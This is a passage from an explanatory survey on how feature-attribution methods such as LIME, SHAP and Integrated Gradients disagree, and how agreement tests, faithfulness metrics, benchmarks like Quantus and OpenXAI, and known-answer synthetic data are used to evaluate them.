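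Rank agreement is strict in another way, since a feature that moves from second to third place adds nothing to the score. Krishna and colleagues also tried a softer version that gives each shared feature a value of 1 − |difference in rank| / k, which raises the score in the example from 0.33 to 0.56. They found somewhat less disagreement with softer measures like this one, but still a good deal.

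### How far six methods agreed on real data

Krishna and colleagues then applied the measures to LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. They used a collection of news sentences, a collection of photographs and two tables, German Credit and COMPAS. COMPAS has seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants, and the model predicts whether a commercial tool rated the person a high or low risk for reoffending. For methods that rely on sampling, they used enough samples that adding more hardly changed the result, so random variation explains little of the disagreement.

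| Data | Methods | Measure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, by word | most pairs | rank agreement, top 11 | under 0.1 |
| News, by word | gradient and gradient times input | feature agreement, top 11 | 0.61 |
| Photographs, by region | LIME and KernelSHAP | rank correlation | 0.90 |
| Photographs, by region | LIME and KernelSHAP | rank agreement | 0.85 |
| Photographs, by pixel | Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad | rank correlation | 0.001 |

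On the news sentences, two methods rarely gave a word the same rank. The top 11 words made up about a quarter of an average sentence, so random rankings would have had a rank agreement of about 0.02 and a feature agreement of about 0.25. The agreement of 0.61 between gradient and gradient times input is well above chance.

The photographs gave the highest and lowest scores, but the methods in those two rows also scored different units. LIME and KernelSHAP scored the same predefined regions of each image, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad scored every pixel. A photograph has far fewer regions than pixels, and a region's score depends on switching off many pixels together, which evens out small differences. The results therefore don't show how much of the gap comes from the methods and how much from the units.

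Low correlations over long lists can also make two explanations look more different than they are. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) gives a sentiment analysis example where nearly all the methods highlighted roughly the same words, yet the average Kendall correlation between their rankings was only 0.01. Kendall's correlation is the share of feature pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so 0.01 means two methods ordered, on average, barely more than half the pairs the same way. Most words in a sentence matter little to the model, but their order counts as much as the order of the few that matter.

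For a neural network on the COMPAS dataset, agreement depended heavily on which two methods were compared. The gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but agreement between methods from different pairs was consistently weaker. For 14 of the 15 possible pairs of methods, the rank correlation was negative for at least some defendants. Feature agreement is less informative here because Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of seven features. Any two such lists share at least three features, so the score can't fall below 0.6, and random lists average 0.71, just under the 0.75 threshold they used for real disagreement.

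On both tables, disagreement was at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression, a simpler model. Krishna and colleagues suggest that each method has more opportunities to be wrong in its own way when the model is complicated. Going from 7 features to 128 changed the overall pattern of disagreement little, although LIME and KernelSHAP agreed much less with the other methods on the largest table.

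### How practitioners chose between conflicting explanations

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed participants pairs of explanations for predictions about COMPAS defendants and asked which one they would rely on. According to the journal version, published in 2024, the study had 25 participants, 13 from universities and 12 from industry. Twelve of the 25 had also been interviewed for the first study.

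Participants judged that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed in 68% of cases. This says little about how often methods disagree in practice, because the researchers set out to choose examples with strong disagreement. (One appendix describes choosing the examples with the highest rank correlation, which would be the opposite and may be a slip.)

When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the cases where it was an option and gradient times input in 7%. In 38% of cases they answered "it depends". Their reasons fell into three main groups:

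- 33% cited the method's theory, its stability or how recently its paper had appeared.
- 32% found that one explanation matched their intuition better.
- 23% considered LIME and SHAP the right methods for tables.

Only the second reason concerns the explanation on the screen, and it can mislead. People who pick the explanation that matches their intuition will tend to reject a correct explanation when the model has learned something wrong, such as relying on patient ID numbers. Participants from universities gave this reason more often than those from industry (40% against 26%), while those from industry put more weight on theory than those from universities (42% against 25%).

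Krishna and colleagues also report that 86% of participants resolved disagreements between explanations by ad hoc rules or didn't know how to resolve them. That is 12 of the 14 people who said they encountered such disagreements at work. Seven used personal rules, such as a favourite method or good documentation, and five had no clear answer. The other two proposed measuring how faithful each explanation was. The sample is too small for the exact percentage to mean much, but none of the 14 described an established procedure.

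### How much agreement raises the chance of being right

An explanation seems more likely to be correct when two methods agree on it, and arithmetic shows when it is. Suppose a model has five input features, and one of them matters most for a certain prediction. Methods A and B each rank that feature first 70% of the time. When either method is wrong, it is equally likely to pick any of the other four, so it ranks each wrong feature first 7.5% of the time.

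If the methods err independently, the chance that both are right is 0.7² = 0.49. The chance that both pick the same wrong feature is 4 × 0.075² = 0.0225. The probability that they are right, given that they agree, is then

0.49 / (0.49 + 0.0225) = 0.956

or about 96%. Now suppose that B merely repeats A's answer half the time and is independent otherwise. They agree and are right with probability ½ × 0.7 + ½ × 0.49 = 0.595, and they agree at all with probability ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.5125 = 0.756. Agreement now means a 79% chance of being right. If B always repeats A, agreement adds nothing and the chance stays at 70%.

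| B repeats A | They agree | Right when they agree | A right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| never | 51% | 96% | 43% |
| half the time | 76% | 79% | 43% |
| always | 100% | 70% | – |

The last column supports treating disagreement as a warning. A disagreement lowers the chance that A is right from 70% to 43%, whether or not B sometimes repeats A, because the two can disagree only when B is not repeating A. Shared errors therefore make disagreements rarer but no less informative. However, as B repeats A more often, the user sees more agreement while each instance becomes weaker evidence that A is right, and the user gets no sign of this weakening.

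Even independent errors can coincide if one wrong feature is especially likely to be picked. If both methods always picked the same wrong feature when they erred, they would have a 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 84% chance of being right when they agreed. An unsuitable baseline might cause this by making one feature look important to every method that used it.

The 70% is only an illustration. The user of a real model knows neither this number nor how often errors coincide. The example also assumes that one feature is the right answer, which some researchers dispute. But it supports two claims in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which compares ways of altering satellite radar images for flood detection. The paper treats strong disagreement as a warning and adds that explanations in high agreement "can still be jointly wrong".

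Agreement is also a poor measure of a method's quality. *Order in the Court* (2021) found low agreement between methods on more complex language models and tasks. If several different rankings are faithful to the model, methods can disagree without any being wrong. Treating agreement as a measure of quality would turn these results into evidence that at most one of the tested methods could be close to an ideal explanation. *Order in the Court* therefore recommends that practitioners stop using agreement to evaluate methods, and takes low agreement to mean only that the methods are not interchangeable.

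Some evidence links agreement to correctness, but it concerns agreement between models rather than between methods. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) applied the same explanation method to several equally accurate models. When the models' explanations agreed more, they were closer to the process that had generated the data. This helps a researcher who wants to learn about the data, but not someone who needs to know what one particular model computed, because a correct explanation of an unusual model would differ from the explanations of the others.

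### Which methods share assumptions

Errors are more likely to coincide when methods rest on the same assumption, and the formulas show which ones do.

| Pair | Access | What they share |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient and SmoothGrad | both internals | slopes at or near the input, no baseline |
| Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients | both internals | slopes multiplied by distance from a zero baseline |
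| LIME and KernelSHAP | both outputs | a linear fit to copies with features switched off |
| KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP | outputs; tree structure | Shapley values |
| Occlusion and Integrated Gradients | outputs; internals | the baseline, if the user gives both the same one |

The first two pairs are the ones that agreed strongly on the COMPAS data. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) shows that the methods in the second pair, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, are closely related. Both can be understood as fitting a simple function to the model by matching its gradients at scaled-down copies of the input, ξx. For Integrated Gradients, ξ ranges evenly from 0 to 1, while for gradient times input it stays very close to 1. Gradient times input is thus Integrated Gradients restricted to the end of the line from zero to the input. The two methods will agree if the model's gradient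 hardly changes along that line, and both will be affected if zero is a poor baseline.

The table also shows that classifying methods as model-agnostic or model-specific is a poor way to judge whether their results are independent. KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP need different access to the model but are designed to compute the same quantity, so running one method of each kind does not necessarily give two independent explanations. The gradient and Integrated Gradients both need the model's internals, yet their explanations consistently disagreed on the COMPAS data.

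Choosing methods with different assumptions also makes their disagreement harder to interpret. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that disagreement is informative only when methods use the same baseline and perturbations and treat absent features alike. The gradient and KernelSHAP do not meet these conditions, so "it would be strange if they agreed". The paper recommends first checking that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same features, then comparing how they fill in absent features.

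Explanation methods are easier to compare when they share choices such as the baseline, but sharing those choices makes their errors less independent. Methods that share all of them, like TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP under matching settings, can only check each other's calculations. Methods that make different choices can support each other when they agree, but a disagreement may only mean that they answer different questions. The best comparison changes only what the user doubts, such as the calculation if they suspect a sampling error, or the baseline if they suspect a problem there.

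A related approach is to look for inputs on which methods agree. *GRANITE* (2026) links disagreement to interactions and correlations between features, and divides the inputs into regions where explanations are more consistent.

### Averaging several methods into one

Some researchers respond to disagreement by combining the explanations. *MESD* (2026) describes the basic recipe. It divides each method's attributions by the sum of their absolute values, so that all methods have the same scale, and takes a weighted average:

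φ_ens = Σ w_e φ^(e), where the weights w_e are at least 0 and add up to 1

The user can set the weights or adjust them to favour more reliable methods. But favouring reliable methods requires knowing which ones are reliable, and people turned to averaging because they didn't know this.

The consensus function in *Fighting the disagreement in Explainable Machine Learning with consensus* (Banegas-Luna, Martínez-Cortés and Pérez-Sánchez, 2023) also takes into account the model's accuracy and the probability of the predicted class. On four synthetic datasets, it gave more consistent explanations than other consensus functions. *WISCA* (2025) first rescales each method's attributions to run from 0 to 1, which can mislead when the attributions are signed. Attributions of −4, 0 and 4 become 0, 0.5 and 1, so the feature that counted strongly against the prediction looks less important than the one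 that had no effect.

The choice of rescaling can determine which feature ranks first. Suppose method A gives three features scores of 6, 3 and 1, and method B gives them scores of 3, 8 and 9. The table shows the average scores after two common kinds of rescaling.

| Rescaling | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| divide by the sum | 0.375 | 0.35 | 0.275 |
| divide by the largest value | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.58 |

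Dividing by the sum puts x₁ first. Dividing by the largest value puts x₂ first, although neither method did.

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) raises this objection in a study of credit risk. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features but ordered them differently, with a Kendall correlation of 0.43. Home ownership ranked first in LIME but eleventh in SHAP. The study concludes that an average of two such rankings "is not the consensus of anything; it is an artefact of the normalisation". It argues that reporting the features both methods select, without ranking them, is more defensible.

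Averaging can still cancel errors that differ between methods, and Hryniewska-Guzik, Sawicki and Biecek (2024) measured some gains in *NormEnsembleXAI*. They combined twelve methods from Captum on photographs and scored the results with tests from Quantus. One test removes pixels in order of their attributions and records the model's output. The twelve methods averaged 0.051, while the best simple averages scored 0.023, where lower is better. The average maps also changed less when the image was altered slightly, and their highest point fell on the object more often (79% against 72%). But they were less sparse, spreading the attribution over more pixels.

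The comparison used the typical score of the twelve methods, so it doesn't show that the average beat the best of them. Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues also found that the best recipe depended heavily on the test. They warn that two of their three kinds of rescaling can reverse an attribution's sign because they subtract the mean or median first.

They also tested an ensemble that learns to combine attributions so that the result matches outlines people drew around the object. With automatic weights, the highest point of the combined attribution fell on the object most often, 81% of the time, but the ensemble's score on the pixel-removal test was 0.102, twice as bad as the typical single method's. The outlines mark where the object is, but the model may have relied on something else.

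Averaging methods equally also gives related ones more influence. The twelve included KernelSHAP, Shapley value sampling and GradientSHAP, all built around Shapley values, as well as occlusion and feature ablation, which both remove parts of the image. In the earlier example, if A has an exact copy and both disagree with an independent method, A's answer wins two to one, even though A and the independent method each have a 43% chance of being right.

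### Training a model so that its explanations agree

The model itself can also be changed to make the methods agree. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, trained neural networks to minimise

(1 − λ) · prediction error + λ · disagreement

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much agreement matters. They measured disagreement between the gradient and Integrated Gradients, using both the correlation of the raw attributions and the correlation of their ranks. A developer can therefore trade some accuracy for more agreement by raising λ.

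On a California housing dataset, training with λ = 0.5 raised the pairwise rank agreement between these two methods from 87% to 96% on held-out examples. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which were not used in training, rose from 56% to 79%. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on an electricity dataset, and the networks remained more accurate than linear models on all three datasets.

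Agreement is weaker evidence when a developer has trained the model for it, since the training rewards agreement whether or not the explanations are correct. Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge that consensus alone doesn't make a model more interpretable, and they tested whether training for it had made the explanations useless. They added random features with no predictive value and counted how often at least one appeared among an explanation's top five features. For LIME on the electricity data, this fell from 11.8% of explanations without the agreement term to 9.1% with it, compared with more than 98% for random rankings. For SmoothGrad on bank-marketing data, it fell from 43.1% to under 1%.

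The test rules out explanations that don't depend on the model at all. It can't show that the methods rank the useful features correctly, because the researchers had no ground truth for those features.

The extra agreement could be legitimate if the training produced a simpler model, since several methods give the same answer on a linear function. The networks did become closer to linear as λ rose. But when Schwarzschild and colleagues used weight decay, a standard penalty on large parameters, to make other networks similarly close to linear, agreement hardly improved. This is not very surprising, because even on a linear model a feature's Shapley value depends on how far the feature's value is from its average, while its gradient does not, so the two can rank features differently. They would agree more often if a few coefficients were much larger than the rest. Training for agreement might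 produce such coefficients, and the explanations would then be correct for the new network but would give no information about the one it replaced.

A company can also produce consensus without retraining the model, by running six methods and publishing only the two that agree. That agreement can mean very little, because with five features, at least two of the six methods must put the same feature first even if all six choose at random. Researchers have also built models specifically to mislead LIME and SHAP. An auditor using agreement as evidence therefore needs to choose the methods and settings before seeing the results, and to know whether the developer trained the model to make the methods agree.

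## The view that explanations can be scored by tests on the model

Measures of agreement compare explanations only with one another. Many researchers prefer to compare each explanation with the model's behaviour. This does not require knowing the correct explanation, since anyone who can run the model can change an input and observe the output. If an explanation attributes a loan refusal mainly to income, changing the income should change the predicted risk more than changing other features.

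The case for such tests is strong. An explanation implies something about how the model behaves, and a user can check that by running the model. The user can change one feature while holding all the others fixed, which is rarely possible in an experiment on people, and a trial usually takes a fraction of a second. The tests also don't depend on what people find convincing, so an explanation that correctly shows a model relying on patient ID numbers scores well even if it looks odd. Chen and colleagues relied on this reasoning in their test on loan data.

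The common tests differ in what they change and in what the user has to supply.

| Test | What it changes | What the user supplies | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | removes features, highest-ranked first | replacement values | low |
| Insertion | restores features to a blank input, highest-ranked first | a blank input | high |
| Remove-and-retrain (ROAR) | removes top features from the data and trains a new model | training data, many training runs | large fall in accuracy |
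| Prediction gap, important features (PGI) | adds noise to the top features | amount of noise | high |
| Prediction gap, unimportant features (PGU) | adds noise to all the other features | amount of noise | low |
| Infidelity | makes any chosen set of changes | the set of changes | low |
| Max-sensitivity | shifts the input slightly and explains it again | size of the shift | low |

### Deletion and insertion

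A deletion test replaces the input's features with baseline values one at a time, from highest-ranked to lowest, and records the model's output after each replacement. The score is the area under the curve of outputs. A good ranking makes the output fall early, so the area is small. An insertion test starts from a baseline, such as a blurred photograph, and restores the features in the same order, so a good ranking gives a large area.

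For example, let f = 0.5x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.2x₃, with the input (1, 1, 1) and a baseline of zeros.

| Ranking | Outputs in deletion | Area | Outputs in insertion | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 1, 0.5, 0.2, 0 | 0.40 | 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1 | 0.60 |
| x₃, x₂, x₁ | 1, 0.8, 0.5, 0 | 0.60 | 0, 0.2, 0.5, 1 | 0.40 |

Random rankings average 0.50 on both tests. The tests use only the order of the features, so attributions of 0.9, 0.06 and 0.04 would score the same as the correct 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Two shorter versions stop after the top k features. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the model's output when those features are removed, which should be large, and sufficiency is the fall when only those features are kept, which should be small.

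The program also has to place features with negative attributions in the removal order. In *BEExAI*, a benchmark for tabular data, Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry (2024) ranked features by signed attribution for classifiers, but by absolute value when the model predicted an amount, such as the price of a diamond. When they used signed attributions for diamond prices, the curve fell, levelled off, and fell again at the end, when the program removed the features with large negative attributions.

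A more serious problem is that the altered inputs can be unlike the training data. Black patches on a photograph may lower the model's output just because they are unusual, even if the pixels they hide did not matter.

### Retraining after removal

In 2018, Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain) to rule out the possibility that accuracy falls only because masked inputs are unfamiliar to the model. The researcher uses the explanation method to rank the features in each example of a dataset, masks the top-ranked ones, say the top 30%, and trains a new model on the masked data, so that masked inputs are familiar to it. If the new model's accuracy falls much further than it does after random masking, the explanation method found features that carried useful information. A companion test, keep and retrain (KAR), keeps only the top-ranked features, and the new model should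 stay accurate if the explanation method is good.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* counts ROAR among the more defensible tests because it controls for unusual inputs, but ROAR requires so much computation that it has been confined to small studies. Comparing six methods at five levels of masking, with five training runs each, takes 150 models. ROAR also tests a different model from the one the user wanted to explain. A retrained model can switch to features that the original ignored, and its accuracy may then stay high even though the explanation of the original was correct.

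### Adding noise instead of removing features

PGI and PGU keep the original model and stay closer to the original input. Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, define them as

PGI = average of |f(x) − f(x′)|, with small random noise added to the top k features

PGU = average of |f(x) − f(x′)|, with the noise added to all the other features

where x′ is the noisy copy and f gives a probability. A high PGI means that the output responds to the features that the explanation ranked highest. A low PGU means that it hardly responds to the rest. To avoid choosing a single k, Agarwal and colleagues compute both for every k and report the area under the curve.

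Tests that add small noise to an input and tests that remove it entirely can favour opposite explanations, even on a linear function. In the earlier investment example, C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, with $100,000 in the first investment and $1,000 in the second. Noise with a standard deviation of $1 moves C by 0.84 on average when added to x₁ and by 8.0 when added to x₂. PGI with k = 1 therefore favours the gradient, which ranks the second investment first. But removing the first investment lowers C by $105,000 and removing the second lowers it by only $10,000, so deletion favours gradient times input. Both tests measure the function correctly, but PGI is suited to deciding where to put the next dollar, while deletion is suited to explaining where the money came from.

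### Infidelity

PGI and deletion use an explanation only to rank the features. Infidelity also tests the sizes of the attributions, by treating them as a forecast. If I is the amount subtracted from each feature, an attribution φ forecasts that the output will fall by Σ Iᵢφᵢ. Infidelity is the average squared error of that forecast:

INFD = average over I of [ Σ Iᵢφᵢ − (f(x) − f(x − I)) ]²

A score of zero means that the attributions exactly predict how the output changes for every tested change to the input. The formula multiplies each attribution by the size of the change to its feature, so φ must be in units of output per unit of input, like a gradient. Shapley values, occlusion and Integrated Gradients give each feature's whole contribution, so a program must first divide each contribution by the feature's distance from the baseline.

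The user's choice of which changes to test can determine which method scores best. The earlier example, f = x₁·x₂² at (2, 1) with a baseline of zeros, is an easy way to check this. Dividing gradient times input by the input gives the gradient, so the two share a row in the table.

| Method | Reduce one feature by 0.1 | Remove one feature | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.0002 | 2 | 16 |
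| Integrated Gradients | 0.033 | 1.11 | 0 |
| Shapley values | 0.040 | 1 | 0 |
| Occlusion | 0.016 | 0 | 4 |

The gradient is best for small changes, and occlusion is best for single removals. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values are exact when both features are removed together, because their attributions add up to the total change. If the test gives equal weight to removing each feature alone and removing both, the best possible attribution is 4/3 for each feature, which none of these methods returns.

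That best attribution always has a formula. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* explains, it is the least-squares fit to the chosen changes:

φ* = (average of I·Iᵀ)⁻¹ · (average of I·(f(x) − f(x − I)))

A low infidelity score shows that an explanation is close to the best linear prediction of how the model's output responds to one kind of change to the input. Users should choose the kind of change that fits their question before they see the scores.

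### Stability under small input changes

Stability tests compare explanations of nearly identical inputs. Max-sensitivity is the largest change in the attributions within a radius r of the input:

SENS = max ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖ over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

A low score means an applicant whose income differed by a few pounds would get almost the same explanation. Software estimates the maximum by explaining a sample of nearby inputs, which is slow for methods that already need many queries. With 20 nearby inputs and 200 queries per explanation, one score takes over 4,000 runs of the model.

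Agarwal and colleagues use relative measures of stability. Relative input stability divides the percentage change in the explanation by the percentage change in the input, and takes the largest ratio among nearby inputs with the same predicted class. If a 1% change in the input produces a 3% change in the attributions, the ratio is 3. Relative output stability divides by the change in the prediction instead, and relative representation stability by the change in the network's internal values. Dividing by the change in the prediction is a useful correction, since an explanation should change when the model's behaviour does.

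A method that returned the same attributions for every input would have a perfect max-sensitivity of zero but explain nothing. Stability scores are therefore useful mainly for choosing among methods that already do well on a faithfulness test.

### Quantus and OpenXAI

Captum has only two of these tests, infidelity and sensitivity. *Quantus* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2023) describes a library devoted to scoring explanations, with tests in six groups. The counts below come from that paper's comparison of libraries.

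- Faithfulness (9 tests): whether features with larger attributions affect the output more. Deletion and infidelity belong here.
- Robustness (4): whether explanations stay stable under slight changes to the input.
- Localisation (6): whether the attribution falls inside a region that someone has marked, such as the outline of an object.
- Complexity (3): whether the explanation relies on few features.
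- Randomisation (2): whether the explanation changes after someone scrambles the model's parameters or the training labels. An explanation that stays the same can't depend on what the model learned.
- Axiomatic (3): whether the explanation has properties such as completeness.

The library has grown since, and Sithakoul and colleagues counted 37 tests in 2024. Only some of them measure whether an explanation is right about the model. Localisation tests don't, because they check whether the explanation highlights the object in the image, and the model may have relied on the background.

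Quantus can test an explanation without information about how it was made. The user gives it the model, a batch of inputs, their classes and the attributions, then selects a test by name. `PixelFlipping(perturb_baseline="black", abs=True)` runs a deletion test on images, with black as the replacement colour and pixels ranked by absolute attribution. Hedström and colleagues built in warnings about such settings because the results can depend heavily on them.

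OpenXAI also supplies the data and models, so that different researchers can run the same comparison. It has seven real datasets and one synthetic one, with a logistic regression and a neural network for each. Users can compare six methods, including LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, with one another and with random attributions. Of its eleven metrics, PGI and PGU measure faithfulness without a known answer, and three measure stability. OpenXAI uses the other six, the agreement measures of Krishna and colleagues, to compare an explanation with a known answer. Users can also compute any metric separately for two groups, such as men and women, to check whether one gets worse explanations.

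Agarwal and colleagues explained a logistic regression on HELOC, a dataset of 9,871 people with home-equity credit lines. The gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and LIME all had a PGI of 0.076. SHAP scored 0.045 and gradient times input scored 0.046, not far above the 0.039 for random attributions.

SHAP's score doesn't show that it was nearly useless, because PGI adds small noise and so gives higher scores for picking features with steep slopes, while SHAP and gradient times input also depend on each feature's value. Integrated Gradients as defined earlier would too, and with a zero baseline it would rank a logistic regression's features exactly as gradient times input does. Its score matched the gradient's instead, so OpenXAI apparently ran a version without the final multiplication by the input, which the method's name on the leaderboard doesn't show.

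### More than 400 metrics

Quantus and OpenXAI contain a small share of the tests that researchers have proposed. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 1,459 papers and found 362 that introduced a way to score explanations automatically, or a variant of one. They merged the more than 400 metrics in these papers into 41 groups, then sorted the groups by how far each test intervenes.

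| What the test does | Groups | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| examines the explanation alone | 13 | number of features used |
| also observes the model, without changing anything | 13 | running time |
| changes the input | 7 | deletion, max-sensitivity |
| changes the model | 6 | ROAR, scrambled parameters |
| needs special data or a readable model | 2 | comparison with a known answer |

Faithfulness, which the review calls fidelity, gets the most attention, with 18 of the 41 groups measuring it directly. Seventy-five papers propose tests that alter features in the order an explanation gives, while only 10 propose tests that retrain the model. These figures count proposals, so they don't show how often people use each test.

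Dembinsky and colleagues found that few metrics have a threshold for a good score. For example, a deletion score of 0.4 is hard to interpret without knowing what a random ranking would get on the same model. They recommend comparing with a random explanation and running several metrics with different but reasonable settings. They also warn that a correct explanation can look wrong when two features carry the same information, because removing one may leave the output unchanged.

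### Scores from a 2026 benchmark

In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) used Captum to produce explanations and Quantus to score them. They trained a logistic regression, a random forest and a boosted tree ensemble on each of 32 datasets. They then explained predictions with LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation, which is occlusion applied to the columns of a table.

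The table gives average scores for the largest group of models, those with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that combines precision and recall) of 70 to 75%. It covers only examples that all three models classified correctly.

| Test | LIME | KernelSHAP | Feature ablation | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness estimate | 0.196 | 0.450 | 0.905 | high |
| Selectivity | 0.495 | 0.500 | 0.488 | low |
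| Average sensitivity | 0.170 | 1.110 | 0.134 | low |
| Max-sensitivity | 0.375 | 1.765 | 0.837 | low |

The faithfulness estimate and selectivity both measure faithfulness, but their results differ. Feature ablation leads on the faithfulness estimate, which is the correlation between a method's attributions and the changes in the model's output when the test alters the features. Feature ablation computes its attributions from almost the same changes, so it would score well on nearly any model, and Pereira and colleagues give this as the likely reason for its lead. On selectivity, which is a deletion test, the three methods score about the same.

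The stability scores also need careful interpretation. KernelSHAP had only 200 samples per explanation, while the datasets averaged 93 features before encoding, so much of its instability may be sampling error that more samples would remove. The choice between LIME and feature ablation depends on whether the user cares more about the typical change or the worst one.

Tests also conflict in benchmarks that include model-specific methods. Sithakoul and colleagues explained a neural network that predicted diamond prices. The gradient had by far the lowest faithfulness correlation of six methods (0.302, against 0.728 to 0.884 for the others) but the best infidelity (0.098, against 0.100 to 0.107). Its lead in infidelity was within the variation between runs. But across the benchmark's roughly 50 datasets, the gradient ranked first on infidelity for 45% of the neural networks, while a sampling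 version of Shapley values ranked first at least 59% of the time on four other faithfulness tests.

### Scoring with real data only

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, object to scoring explanations on altered inputs. Generalising the infidelity example, they argue that choosing the test largely amounts to choosing the method. If a test compares an explanation's predictions with the model's outputs on altered copies of an input, the explanation fitted most closely to those copies necessarily scores best. With squared errors and random noise, that explanation is a form of LIME. It becomes the gradient as the noise shrinks, and it becomes SHAP if the test instead replaces features with their average values and uses suitable weights.

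They propose three principles for a better test:

- *Local contextualisation.* The score should take the input into account, so that one fixed explanation doesn't come out best for every input.
- *Model relativism.* The score should take the model into account, so that a different explanation can come out best when the model changes.
- *On-manifold evaluation.* The score should not depend on how the model behaves on inputs unlike the real data.

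PGI and PGU satisfy the first two principles but not the third. Rawal and colleagues designed AXE (ground-truth Agnostic eXplanation Evaluation) to satisfy all three. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on every row of a real dataset and store its predictions.
2. Take the n features with the largest attributions, ignoring sign, from the explanation under test.
3. Find the k rows closest to the input on those n features alone.
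4. Use the stored predictions for those rows to guess the model's prediction for the input.

The score is the accuracy of these guesses. Each explanation selects its own features and therefore its own neighbours. The user can also repeat the procedure for every n and take the area under the curve, which makes the score depend on the whole ranking.

A small example shows why this can work. The data form four clusters, centred on (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2), and the model predicts 1 whenever x₁ is above zero. For the input (2, 2), an explanation that ranks x₁ first selects neighbours from the two right-hand clusters, where every prediction is 1, and scores about 1. An explanation that ranks x₂ first selects neighbours from the two upper clusters, where half the predictions are 0, and scores about 0.5. PGI gives both explanations the same score until the noise is large enough to push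 x₁ below zero, and noise that large often produces points outside all the clusters. The example puts PGI at a disadvantage because the model returns only 0 or 1. If the model returned probabilities, smaller noise could reveal the difference.

Rawal and colleagues also scored four explanations of one prediction by a neural network that had classified a patient as diabetic. With n = 4 and k = 5, the scores were:

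| Explanation | AXE score |
|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.8 |
| LIME | 0.6 |
| Gradient | 0.4 |

With five neighbours, each person accounts for a step of 0.2. All five of the people most similar to the patient on SHAP's top four features had the same prediction, compared with two of five for the gradient. The example shows how the calculation works, but one patient is far too little evidence to rank the methods.

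AXE scores also need a baseline. If a model predicts "will repay" for 90% of applicants, even neighbours chosen on irrelevant features would recover about 90% of its predictions. The number of neighbours, k, seems to matter less, since scores for k = 1, 3, 5 and 9 broadly agreed in Rawal and colleagues' experiments.

AXE and the perturbation tests differ mainly in how they treat correlated features. Suppose the four-cluster data had a third feature, x₃, that always equalled x₁, and the model ignored x₃. An explanation that ranked x₃ first would get a perfect AXE score, although changing x₃ never changes the output. The two features are equal in every real row, so finding out which one the model uses requires an altered input.

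Rawal and colleagues based AXE on research suggesting that explanations are useful when they help people predict what a model will do, and x₃ is as good as x₁ for that purpose. But an auditor who needs to know whether a bank's model uses an applicant's sex, or only features correlated with it, has to change the recorded sex and run the model again. The auditor then has to trust that the model treats altered inputs as it treats real ones. A dishonest developer can build a model that doesn't, and Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on this case.

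## The view that methods should be tested where the answer is known

Some researchers want to test explanation methods before trusting them, as a laboratory checks a balance with a standard weight. They build data or a model whose important features they know in advance, run the method, and measure how far its attributions are from the known answer.

The comparisons discussed so far can't replace testing methods where the answer is known. Two methods can agree because they share an error, and a deletion or infidelity score depends on which changes to the input researchers chose to test. When the answer is known, a perfect score has a clear meaning. Researchers can also change one property of the data at a time, such as the correlation between features, and see when a method starts to fail. *EXACT* (2024), which describes a platform for such tests, argues that they should come first. Other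 qualities of an explanation matter later, once methods consistently give correct answers on data with known properties.

### Planting the answer in the data

The simplest design is an artificial dataset. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) presents XAI-Bench, a collection of tables whose features follow a known distribution. In the basic version, every pair of features has the same correlation ρ, and a formula such as a weighted sum turns the features into labels. The researchers train a model on the table and compute that model's exact Shapley values. This requires the model's average output for every combination of present features, and few real tables have enough rows to calculate it. XAI-Bench doesn't need those rows because an equation gives the distribution of the absent features.

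The answer key therefore describes the trained model and not just the planted weights. By default, though, it uses the observational form of the Shapley value, which can credit features that the model ignores. Suppose that f = x₁, both features average zero, and ρ = 0.5. When only x₂ is present, the expected value of x₁ is 0.5x₂, so

φ₂ = ½[(0.5x₂ − 0) + (x₁ − x₁)] = 0.25x₂

An explanation that assigned x₂ zero attribution would score lower, even though changing x₂ never changes the output. Users can switch to the interventional form, which assigns x₂ zero.

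Liu and colleagues explained a neural network trained on features with a correlation of 0.5. Estimates from SHAPR, a version of SHAP that accounts for correlations between features, had a correlation of 0.93 with the exact values, compared with 0.81 for standard SHAP and 0.71 for LIME. SHAPR's higher correlation is unsurprising, since the exact values are the observational values it estimates.

In OpenXAI, Agarwal and colleagues use a different generator. It places the data in well-separated clusters and gives each cluster its own mask, a list of the features that affect the labels there. Each feature has a one-in-four chance of being on the list. The mask serves as the correct explanation, which therefore comes from the data and not from the model.

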